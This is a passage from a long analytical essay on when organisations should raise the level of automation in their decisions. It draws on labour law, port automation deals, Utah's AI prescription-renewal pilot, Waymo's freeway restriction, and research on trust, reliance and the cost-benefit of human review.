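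The same trigger may not cover every raise in automation. While clerks approve refunds, the system records each clerk's decisions. Once the retailer removes the approval step, the system pays customers by itself and has no clerks' decisions to record. Section 87(1) no. 6 may then give the council a stronger claim over installing the approval button than over removing it, even though removing it takes away the clerks' right to decide. The council could still use section 90, and section 111 if the change were large enough. It could also arrange in advance that any later removal of the button requires a new agreement.

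A ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court on 16 January 2024 shows how narrow the monitoring test can be. A works council argued that an employer had grossly violated the council's rights by allowing staff to use ChatGPT at work through private accounts. As Keßenich explains, the court disagreed because staff used the tool voluntarily in a browser and the employer couldn't see the data the supplier collected. The court saw no risk that staff would feel watched.

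That reasoning makes sense if the consent requirement is meant to prevent surveillance, but if it is meant to control who makes decisions, the reasoning leaves out the unofficial chatbot use that slow approval committees may encourage. Keßenich advises employers to allow only company accounts, because private ones can leak confidential information. An employer that follows this advice gains control of its data, but would probably then need the works council's agreement.

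Germany may soon change these rules. The governing coalition wants to let employers introduce AI faster while keeping co-determination, and expects unions and employers' associations to propose how.

### What a veto is worth

The economic case for a veto starts with costs that the firm doesn't pay. In the good version of the damaged-goods proposal, the retailer gains $2,000 a month by letting the system pay. Suppose clerks lose hours as a result and end up $2,600 a month worse off, even after finding other work. The raise causes a net loss of $600 a month, but the retailer will go ahead because it doesn't bear the clerks' loss. If the clerks have a veto, they will want at least $2,600 a month to give it up, and the retailer will offer at most $2,000, so the raise doesn't happen.

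If the clerks would lose only $1,200 a month, the veto needn't stop the raise, because any monthly payment between $1,200 and $2,000 leaves both sides better off. The veto then determines who gets the gain, and the raise goes ahead as it would have without a veto.

Bargaining can also fail when a deal would help both sides. If the clerks believe the retailer will gain $3,000, they may hold out for $2,500 and get nothing. Even a successful negotiation costs the retailer $14,000 in lost gains if it takes seven months. The danger grows once a firm has spent money it can't recover, because the other side can then demand more. One advantage of the East Coast rule that employers must complete the procedure before they buy is that neither side has to negotiate over a crane that is already on the dock and sitting idle.

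A veto can also help the firm that grants it, because authority motivates people only if they expect to keep it. A contract that protected the clerk's right of approval until 2030 would give her that security, but the retailer could not remove it before then, even if the system became much better than she is.

Dockworkers' unions have long traded consent for money. According to Labor Notes, shipping companies have paid dockworkers "container royalties" since 1960 to compensate for work lost to containers. The current contract restores these payments on the full tonnage, so workers share in the gains when a port handles more cargo. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers on the Pacific Coast, says the union accepted automated terminals in 2008 in exchange for substantial benefits. FreightWaves reported in *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* that the East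 Coast contract limits automation and raises pay by 62% over six years. However, the union had won the promise of that rise before the two sides settled the automation clauses.

Automation's effect on productivity and jobs is less clear. The Pacific Maritime Association cites a study of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, co-authored by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley. The study found that automated terminals handled 44% more containers than the others during the pandemic-era supply crisis. Between 2015 and 2021, paid union hours also grew more than twice as much at the automated terminals. Fortune, however, reported that automated vehicles at West Coast ports had eliminated hundreds of jobs.

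Both accounts could be true. For example, a port might have two terminals that each handle 1 million containers and use one paid hour per container. One automates and then needs 0.7 paid hours per container. Trade then grows to 3 million containers, of which the automated terminal takes 1.9 million and the other 1.1 million. Paid hours rise by 33% at the automated terminal and by 10% at the other. But the port provides 2.43 million paid hours in total, compared with 3 million if neither terminal had automated and the same cargo had still come.

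It is hard to know whether the same cargo would have come without automation. Employers say it wouldn't have. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) argues that most ports have no spare land, so they can grow only by fitting more cargo into the space they have. If the imaginary port could have handled only 2.4 million containers without automation, it would have offered slightly less work than it does now. The 44% figure can't settle the question, because the terminals that automated may have been larger or better placed to begin with, and the fact sheet doesn't adjust for this. The fact sheet also comes from one side of the dispute, and its argument is strongest for ports that really have run out of land.

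Neither a union nor an employer has much reason to protect people outside the bargain. Suppose that after a raise in automation, the clerks lose $1,200 a month, the retailer gains $2,000, and customers lose $900 through wrong refusals. The three groups together lose $100 a month, yet the retailer could pay the clerks $1,500 a month and both would sign. Losses like the customers' are a reason to give a regulator a say.

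### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

In Utah, a state office can let a company try out an AI system that existing rules would otherwise block. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, so that agency can veto the trial.

In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. It allows the system to renew existing prescriptions from a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. In return, the licensing division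 agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The system issues renewals, and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards.
3. The system issues renewals, and clinicians check a random sample.

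The first phase is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and raising the level to the second phase needs the office's approval. Accounts differ on how much checking remains after that. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says the plan is to review every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a 10% sample will be reviewed.

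The office has made the first raise harder to get. Originally, Doctronic could qualify for the second phase once the system had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, the system could have started renewing a rarely used drug by itself based on its record with common ones. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

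Seven months into the trial, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious in 31% of cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company helped produce the evidence for its own raise, though the state has begun an independent review.

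Doctors on the state's medical licensing board had much less power than the agencies. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board said it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the agreement already set out a route to the later phases. The board has since formed a working group that discusses proposals with the office before approval, but it still has no veto.

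Federal regulators have been less involved. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah can't waive federal law. If a federal regulator could stop a raise but chooses not to, the company can go ahead without meeting any federal conditions.

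Either Utah's office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. This protects patients better than a fixed contract would, because the state needn't wait until 2030 to correct a mistake, but it gives Doctronic less security than a Pacific port employer has when it buys a crane.

The programme has grown all the same. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies and the involvement of two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health. One of the companies, Nolla Health, is allowed to use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with pre-approved topical medicines. Doctronic's system can only continue a treatment that a clinician chose, so the state has extended automation to a decision that the first pilot left to people.

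### California and Waymo's freeway rides

California can also restrict driverless cars, and on 11 November 2026 it barred those of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that several cars had entered an area closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although California could require this only within the state.

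The state lowered the level of automation for only one class of decisions. A week later, Waymo's cars were still driving themselves on city streets. A limited restriction is easier to justify than a complete ban, because the incidents revealed a problem with freeway closures but gave little evidence about how the cars handle city junctions.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. An average over those miles can't show that the cars deal safely with rare events such as freeway closures. But if the cars are safer than people on ordinary stretches of freeway, the ban will cause some injuries when passengers travel with human drivers instead. The regulator is likely to hear about every driverless car that enters a closure, but nobody will trace an ordinary crash back to the ban. The regulator, like the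 retailer's risk function, therefore has a stronger incentive to refuse automation than to allow it.

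## Why trusting a system is not the same as delegating to it

Trust affects what people delegate to a system, but so do several other things, and in an organisation the person who trusts the system is often not the one who delegates to it. California's regulator could believe every figure in Waymo's safety analysis and still keep the company's cars off freeways. On the refund desk, one clerk may think the system excellent and still check its payments, while a colleague who thinks it careless approves everything because the queue is long. A manager therefore can't safely assume that staff will use a system more if they trust it more, or that heavy use means they trust it.

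### Trust as one cause among several

The standard account of how trust works comes from Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that draws on studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she faces uncertainty and has something to lose. It forms part of a chain that leads from belief to behaviour. For a clerk, the chain would run like this:

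1. She forms beliefs about the system from its record, from what she understands of how it works, and from what colleagues say about it.
2. Those beliefs lead her to trust it more or less.
3. She forms an intention to rely on it or not. Her trust feeds into this, but so do her workload, the risk she sees, the effort of using the system and her confidence in her own judgement.
4. She acts on that intention, unless she runs out of time or someone has set the system up wrongly.

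A clerk who trusts the system completely may therefore ignore it because opening it takes longer than looking up the order herself.

In the experiments that Lee and See review, operators who trusted themselves more than the automatic controller tended to run the plant by hand. Their self-confidence wasn't always justified. In one experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

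Reliance also affects trust. A clerk who ignores a system's advice can still see whether it was right, but when a system acts, she can see how well it does so only by letting it. If she distrusts it and doesn't use it, she never sees the performance that might change her mind. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after a faulty machine improves. This feedback can also push people towards fully manual or fully automatic control, so two clerks who start with almost the same opinion of the refund system could be working in opposite ways a month later.

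Even a perfect measure of how often people rely on a system wouldn't show whether they rely on it at the right moments. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and two clerks each accept 90 of them. The first accepts 81 of the right ones and nine of the wrong ones. The second accepts 88 of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. A usage report would show no difference between them, though the first clerk accepts more than four times as many wrong recommendations.

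In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate" only for the skill of telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured this skill, 20 of them with novices. Attempts to improve it helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. A firm that adds explanations to its refund system to win its clerks' trust can't assume that the clerks will also get better at spotting the system's errors.

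### What people choose once they trust a system

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, by Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), measured both trust and the wish to delegate. The 56 participants each watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI system, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

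| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully | Share delegating fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (odds ratio 14.97, 95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). Yet participants chose full delegation in only 12.2% of the 392 trials. When their trust rating was 3 or 4, they kept some control in 79.3% of trials.

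These figures are compatible because a large increase in the odds of full delegation can still leave it unlikely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 15 raises a 2% chance of delegating fully to about 23%. Much of the effect of trust also came from people moving from rejecting the system to using it with checks.

The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by 22% with each further video, even after the researchers accounted for trust, which showed no such trend. Over seven videos, that would more than triple the odds. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether participants were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. The pattern resembles the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users, and it suggests that people can delegate more without trusting the system more.

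The participants were engineering students at one Italian university, most of them computer scientists, who may be unusually ready to check a machine's work. They also reported intentions without handing over a real task, so they could promise to check the output without spending any time on it. At work, every check would take time from a clerk with 40 requests waiting, and the study therefore probably overstates how much checking people who trust a system would do there.

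Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Trust again strongly predicted how much people would delegate, but they wanted the agent to do the entire task in only 15% of answers overall and 11.1% of answers about work. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted the agent to do less than others who trusted it equally. Those who expected to save money wanted it to do more.

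One respondent wanted the agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues see this as typical of a wish for bounded autonomy. The evidence is mixed. About a quarter of the written answers asked the agent both to help and to act by itself, but fewer than 9% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. People may take such a right for granted, or may not think of it until they need it. If a firm leaves it to each user to ask for an approval step, few may do so.

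### When checking is worth the trouble

People who trust a system and still check it aren't necessarily being inconsistent. On the refund desk, a check costs $1 of a clerk's time and a false claim costs $40. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the payment is wrong × chance that the check catches it × $40 > $1.

Suppose each check of a payment proposed by the system costs a retailer $1. One clerk trusts the system and thinks only 3% of its proposed payments are wrong. She is very good at spotting false claims and expects to catch them all, so each check saves $1.20 on average and she should keep checking. Her colleague thinks 10% of the payments are wrong, but he catches only one false claim in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. His checks save an average of 57 cents each, so the retailer would do better if he approved the payments without checking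 them.

The clerk who trusts the system more keeps control, while the one who trusts it less should delegate to it. A manager who asked both clerks only how much they trusted the system would wrongly expect the first to delegate. She would also need to know how serious an error would be and how many errors each clerk catches.

### The price of giving up a decision

People also keep decisions for themselves because they like making them. This is hard to show, because someone who refuses to delegate may expect to do the job better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives.

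Researchers paired participants as a principal, who began with the right to decide, and an agent. Whoever held that right chose a project and an effort level, and more effort raised the chance of success. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that effort level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been worth the same to her. Each option was also a gamble with known payoffs, so the researchers later asked her to value both gambles with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more, which means they had demanded a premium for giving up the right to decide.

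In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what they believed about their own and their partner's chances, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

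A clerk who felt the same way about software might delegate to a system only if it were much better than she is. Suppose she earns a bonus for each correct refund and gets 80% of them right. With a premium of 8%, she would delegate only to a system that got at least 87% right, and with a premium of 15%, only to one that got at least 94% right. But the partners in both experiments were people, and the premium may be larger or smaller for a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Trust influenced their choice more when they thought they were dealing with a machine.

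### Systems that people have seen fail

Another reason for keeping control became known as algorithm aversion, after work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants chose whether to base their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, often themselves. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and their results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

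In 2018, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. About a third of participants chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make small adjustments. Being able to adjust the forecasts also improved participants' accuracy, because more of them used the model and stayed close to its forecasts, which were better than their own. How far they could adjust the forecasts made little difference.

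The retailer could try this by letting clerks adjust any of the system's proposed refunds by up to $5. That would limit the harm from bad overrides, such as those in Hoffman and colleagues' hiring study, and give clerks some say, which might win their acceptance. But it wouldn't protect customers who are wrongly refused a refund, because a $5 adjustment can't correct that.

Later research suggests the aversion is less general than its name implies. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Their participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on algorithms for tasks they considered subjective. Clerks might therefore accept a system that calculates a part payment but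 resist one that decides whether an angry customer deserves a goodwill payment.

In Chiatti and colleagues' study, the groups that saw deliberately wrong answers chose weaker forms of delegation, even after the researchers accounted for trust. Only 13 participants were in those groups, so I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), followed 240 people who saw after each attempt whether an AI system had been right. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. They don't seem to have overreacted to failure in general, although the estimate combines their reactions to successes and errors.

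### Delegating to a system one distrusts

The students in Chiatti and colleagues' study delegated in only three of the 175 trials in which their trust was low (2 or lower). But they had no deadline, budget or boss. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

This happened in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a task the company had used to hire data scientists. Using an AI coding agent, the professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so they first had to find a reasonable substitute for that information. The researchers had scored each person's expertise and trust beforehand, and then classified how each person worked.

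| Group | Delegated the work to the agent | Steered it by hand | Refused to start building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts with higher trust | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Experts with lower trust | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Novices with higher trust | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Novices with lower trust | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six people with lower trust delegated, compared with eight of the 14 with higher trust. The sample is far too small to show that distrust makes people delegate, but the results fit the explanation that experts could steer the agent and most novices couldn't. A designer with the lowest trust score in the study said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She finished more of the task than most of the experts but reported little confidence in the result.

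High workload, like a lack of expertise, can keep people from checking a system. Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitoring a reliable automatic system alongside other tasks missed many of its failures, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. If a retailer gives its clerks a second queue, they may stop checking the system even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

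Higher up the organisation, managers face pressure to cut costs. The operations manager, whose budget benefits from more automation while losses from false claims are charged to another account, can propose it without believing that the system is accurate. A manager may also hand a decision to the system so that she is less likely to be blamed for it.

Use of a system is the weakest evidence of trust when management requires it. If the retailer tells clerks to follow the system unless they write a paragraph explaining why not, use will probably rise within a day. Head office might read the new figures as growing trust, but they would look the same if every clerk thought the system was terrible. Clerks can still learn from compulsory use how well the system performs. The retailer will learn what they conclude only if it gives them a way to report it that takes less effort than writing the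 paragraph.

Staff may not notice how much they have handed over. Ma and colleagues asked participants before the task how involved they usually stay when working with an AI agent, then compared the answers with what participants did. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap, since the question was about their normal work. But only four of the 20 participants changed their answer afterwards, so most of the novices apparently didn't see a discrepancy.

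A firm that wants to know how much its staff delegate should therefore look at what they do. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much of a task someone gives to the system, what they inspect afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They suggest reading the three measures together, because someone who hands over a lot but steps in promptly may provide better oversight than someone who hands over little and never checks it. Nobody has tested the method yet. On the refund desk, it would mean logging which claims a clerk opened and which payments they reversed. In Germany, such logging would probably require the works council's consent.

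### When different people trust, delegate and bear the result

In all of these experiments, the same person forms an opinion of the system, decides whether to use it and lives with the outcome. But at the retailer, an engineer and the clerks know the system best, a manager removes the approval, and the customer waits for the money.

Under Lee and See's definition, a person trusts a system only if they depend on it and could be worse off if it fails. A manager who is never worse off when the system makes a false claim hardly needs to trust it in that sense. She can delegate to it because she has a favourable impression of it, which exposes the customer to its errors even if the customer has trusted nobody.

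The person who approves a higher level of automation is often not the one who gives up the decision. The clerk might demand a premium before giving up her decisions about refunds. The manager gives up none of her own decisions, so reluctance to give up control is unlikely to slow her down. She may even gain some control, because she sets the rules for every refund. Experiments on the value of decision rights therefore help to explain why staff resist more automation, but they give little reason to expect managers to be cautious about it.

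A manager's trust is also largely second-hand. Lee and See note that people judge someone they have had no contact with by reputation, gossip and role. We trust an engineer we have never met because we trust the training and regulation behind the job. The manager may likewise trust the refund system because its supplier is well known or the data team seems competent. That can be sensible, but she can't learn from the supplier's reputation how the system handles photographs of broken vases.

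If a manager asks a trusting clerk whether a system is doing well, the answer may mostly reflect the clerk's trust. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more were much more confident in the work they produced with it, but their work was no more complete or valid. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 made an error that inflated its apparent accuracy, and none of the 11 noticed.

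Disagreement between these groups can undo an increase in automation after management has approved it. In the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, some operators rejected the automated controllers, which reduced the controllers' benefits. Computers had moved the operators away from machinery they used to judge by its sound, colour and smell, and one said he felt "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". The operators had lost information that they used to catch faults, which is a reason for caution even for someone who trusts the controller. An engineer looking only at the controller's performance might have seen only a lack of trust.

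Workers and experts still disagree about how much human control a job needs. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. The experts may know more about what the technology can do, while the workers may know more about what goes wrong in the job. A retailer can't use the audit to determine which group is right about refunds.

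There is little field evidence on managers. Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure how much the hiring managers trusted the test, and the managers weren't choosing whether to make it binding. A useful field study would ask managers what they expect from a system before they approve a higher level of automation, record the cost savings they were promised, and compare their expectations with the results. If promised savings predicted approval better than expected accuracy did, a campaign to build managers' trust would address the wrong factor.

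### Trust that carries over to another task

Even when a manager gives her approval because she trusts a system, she may have come to trust it on a different task. Biswas and colleagues gave each of 240 participants the same AI assistant for three tasks in random order. They set its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer.

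Participants carried their impressions of the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points more accurate they believed it was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect. Participants were also more likely to let the assistant answer when they believed it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves, so a mistaken belief could lead directly to a mistaken delegation.

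Some carry-over from one task to the next may be reasonable outside the laboratory, since a model that is good at one kind of office work is often good at another. In this experiment it misled people badly. Participants had no way of knowing that after the 90% task they would work with an assistant that was right either 30% or 60% of the time, or that after the 30% task they would work with a better one.

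Earlier research found that distrust spread less from one machine to another. According to Lee and See, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators can see that two pumps have separate controls, but an AI assistant that checks grammar, plans trips and approves refunds looks like a single system to its users, and they seem to judge it as one. Biswas and colleagues also cite experiments in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones, so keeping systems separate doesn't always prevent the problem.

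The mistake matters most when a firm widens the range of cases a system handles alone. Suppose the operations manager has watched the system handle lost parcels for a year and believes it is right 95% of the time. The experiment suggests that her starting estimate for damaged goods would be 12 to 16 points lower if she had thought the system was right only 55% of the time, although accuracy on lost parcels is little evidence of whether it can judge a photograph. She would also be slow to correct her estimate. If the first month's results justified lowering it by 20 points, she might lower it by 10.

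Distrust can also spread from one task to another. Clerks who see a system write clumsy letters to customers may lose confidence in its arithmetic, even if the arithmetic is flawless. Separate records for each task help, like Utah's separate counts for each group of medicines. A retailer that kept them for parcels, damaged goods and letters would at least give its manager figures to compare with her general impression of the system.

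## What evidence should be required before a raise

A manager with separate records for parcels, damaged goods and letters still has to decide how low an error rate must be before she stops requiring a clerk's approval. The right threshold depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how many errors the clerks would have caught.

### When a review is worth its cost

The test of whether one clerk's check is worthwhile also works for a whole desk. Let p be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, L the loss from each error that gets through, and r the cost of one review. Reviewing every case pays when

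p × c × L > r.

Suppose the retailer's British refund desk also handles 10,000 requests a month, but for more expensive goods. A review costs £2, an error costs £120, and the clerks catch 60% of errors. Reviewing requests then saves money if the system's error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.6 × 120), or about 2.8%.

Suppose the true rate is 4%. The system makes 400 errors a month, of which the clerks catch 240. Managers who look at the finished refunds find the other 160 and see an error rate of 1.6%, below 2.8%. They drop the review, expecting to save its full cost of £20,000 a month. But the 240 errors that the clerks used to catch now get through and cost £28,800, so the retailer is £8,800 a month worse off.

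A manager who knew the rule but used the wrong error rate would make the same mistake. With an error rate of 1.6%, she would expect the clerks to catch 96 errors worth £11,520, and would forecast a gain of £8,480 from doing without the clerks.

The size of the mistake depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. The table varies that share and keeps the true error rate at 4%.

| Share of errors caught | Review pays above | Error rate managers see | Monthly result of dropping review |
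| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.6% | 12.3% | 3.5% | Gain of £13,472 |
| 44% | 3.8% | 2.2% | Loss of £1,120 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.6% | Loss of £8,800 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.4% | Loss of £23,200 |

The better the reviewers are, the better the system looks, and the more the retailer loses by removing them.

The lower catch rates are realistic. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its output. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the retailer should stop paying for its current review, but the system would still make 400 errors a month. Improving the review would be better than dropping it. If the same £2 bought a catch rate of 60%, the retailer would be £8,800 a month better off than with no review.

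The rule also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. The *EduPanel* experts disagreed with about 10% of the system's correct outputs. If clerks reversed 10% of the 9,600 correct refund decisions, they would add 960 errors a month, and an average cost of just over £9 per error would cancel the £8,800 that review is worth. Disagreeing is easier than reversing a decision, so a real refund desk would probably make fewer of these errors, but a firm should count them.

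### Reviewing only some cases

An average error rate can hide large differences between classes of decision. Suppose 3,000 of the British requests concern damaged goods, where the system is wrong 11% of the time, and the other 7,000 have an error rate of 1%. The average is still 4%. If the retailer drops review for the 7,000 easier requests and keeps it for damaged goods, it saves £14,000 and loses £5,040 through extra errors, for a net gain of £8,960 a month. Dropping review for all the requests loses £8,800 a month. The manager can see this difference only if she has kept separate error records for each class.

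The system can also help choose which cases a person sees. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 10,000 requests as doubtful, and these contain 320 of its 400 errors. Reviewing only the flagged cases costs £2,000 and catches 192 errors worth £23,040. Full review costs ten times as much but catches only 48 more errors.

That calculation depends on the flags being good and on reviewers acting on them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated failures of both kinds for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one design, staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged. In another, they also gave ordinary reviews to unflagged cases. When reviewers corrected every real error the AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target under the first design and 27 under the second. When they corrected only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 24.

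Missed flags did less harm to the combined design than failed corrections, because an unflagged case could still get an ordinary review, while a flagged case that a reviewer got wrong was not checked again. A firm that tests only how well the system flags errors would miss the more damaging weakness, so on the refund desk it should also test how clerks handle flagged claims.

### How correction hides the error rate

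The gap between the 4% that the system gets wrong and the 1.6% that managers see is an example of masking, in which human correction hides a system's own error rate. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for it. If "raw" is the share of decisions the system gets right by itself, then

corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × c.

For the British desk, this is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.6, or 0.984. Azevedo's masking index is the corrected figure divided by the raw one. In his example, a system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the delivered work is right 90% of the time. The index is 1.35, which means the system looks 35% more competent than it is.

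The index is less useful when a system is fairly accurate. The refund desk's index is only 1.025, which seems too small to worry about, even though the system makes two and a half times as many errors as managers see. Comparing error rates gives a clearer warning, because the true rate is always 1 ÷ (1 − c) times the visible one, however accurate the system is.

Azevedo also works out how much review a firm needs to reach a target. If the British desk wants at least 98% of refunds to be right, clerks must review about 83% of them. The desk cannot reach 99%, because even full review delivers only 98.4%. In such a case, Azevedo advises against delegating the work as it stands. The firm would need a better system or better reviewers, or it could delegate only the part of the work that the system does well enough.

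Masking gets worse when one system's corrected output feeds another. Suppose a clerk corrects the order details that one system extracts, and a second system uses them to calculate the refund. The second system's good record also depends on the clerk, but a manager who removes her from the first step may look only at that step's errors. In one of Azevedo's simulations, removing the corrections at a single review stage lowered quality in three later branches.

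The algebra is sound, but Azevedo tested the framework mainly on data he simulated from the same assumptions. He also applied it to a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. In the simulations, a policy that used corrected results gave the system 36% more authority than one that used the raw results. Nobody has shown that this figure holds in a working organisation. The model also holds the catch rate constant, but real reviewers may look less carefully as the system improves.

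A firm can avoid the £8,800 mistake without this theory. The review rule uses p and c only as a product, which is the share of cases in which a reviewer rightly corrects the system, so the British desk needs to count only those corrections. It makes 240 a month, each worth £120, for a total of £28,800, while review costs £20,000. The managers made the mistake because they counted the errors that remained instead of those the clerks removed.

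### Measuring the uncorrected rate

The number of corrections clerks make is a good guide to whether the current review is worthwhile. But it doesn't measure how many errors will reach customers once the review is removed, and it also falls if clerks stop reading what they approve. To estimate the errors customers would face, the retailer needs the system's error rate before correction, which it can get in three ways.

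An organisation can test the system by running it silently. The system logs a decision on every request, and clerks decide the same requests without seeing the log. Suppose the system and the clerks disagree on 130 of 2,000 requests. A senior clerk examines these and finds the system wrong in 70 and the clerks wrong in 60, so the system's error rate is at least 3.5%. She also has to check some of the cases on which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. If one in 200 of the agreed cases she checks is wrong, the estimate rises to about 4%.

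Silent running is the safest method because no customer receives the system's decision. For the same reason, it can't show how people will respond to the system. For example, fraudsters who discover that the system accepts a certain kind of photograph will send more of them, but only after it starts paying.

If clerks already see the system's proposals, the log should keep each proposal as it was before correction, along with the final decision. On the British desk, clerks would make justified corrections in 2.4% of cases. That figure covers only the errors they caught, so to get the system's error rate the retailer has to divide it by the catch rate, which it can estimate by planting errors. If clerks catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60% and the system's error rate about 4%. With so few planted errors, though, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to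 72%, which puts the error rate between 3.3% and 5.2%. Azevedo warns that the raw and corrected records can contaminate each other, as they would if a clerk edited a proposal before the software saved it.

**Auditing random cases.** An experienced person decides a random sample of cases again from the original letters and records, without seeing what the system or the clerk decided. The sample has to be random, rather than drawn from complaints, because customers the system wrongly refuses may complain but those it wrongly pays never will. Audits cost more per case than the other two methods, but only audits can continue unchanged once the clerk's approval is no longer required.

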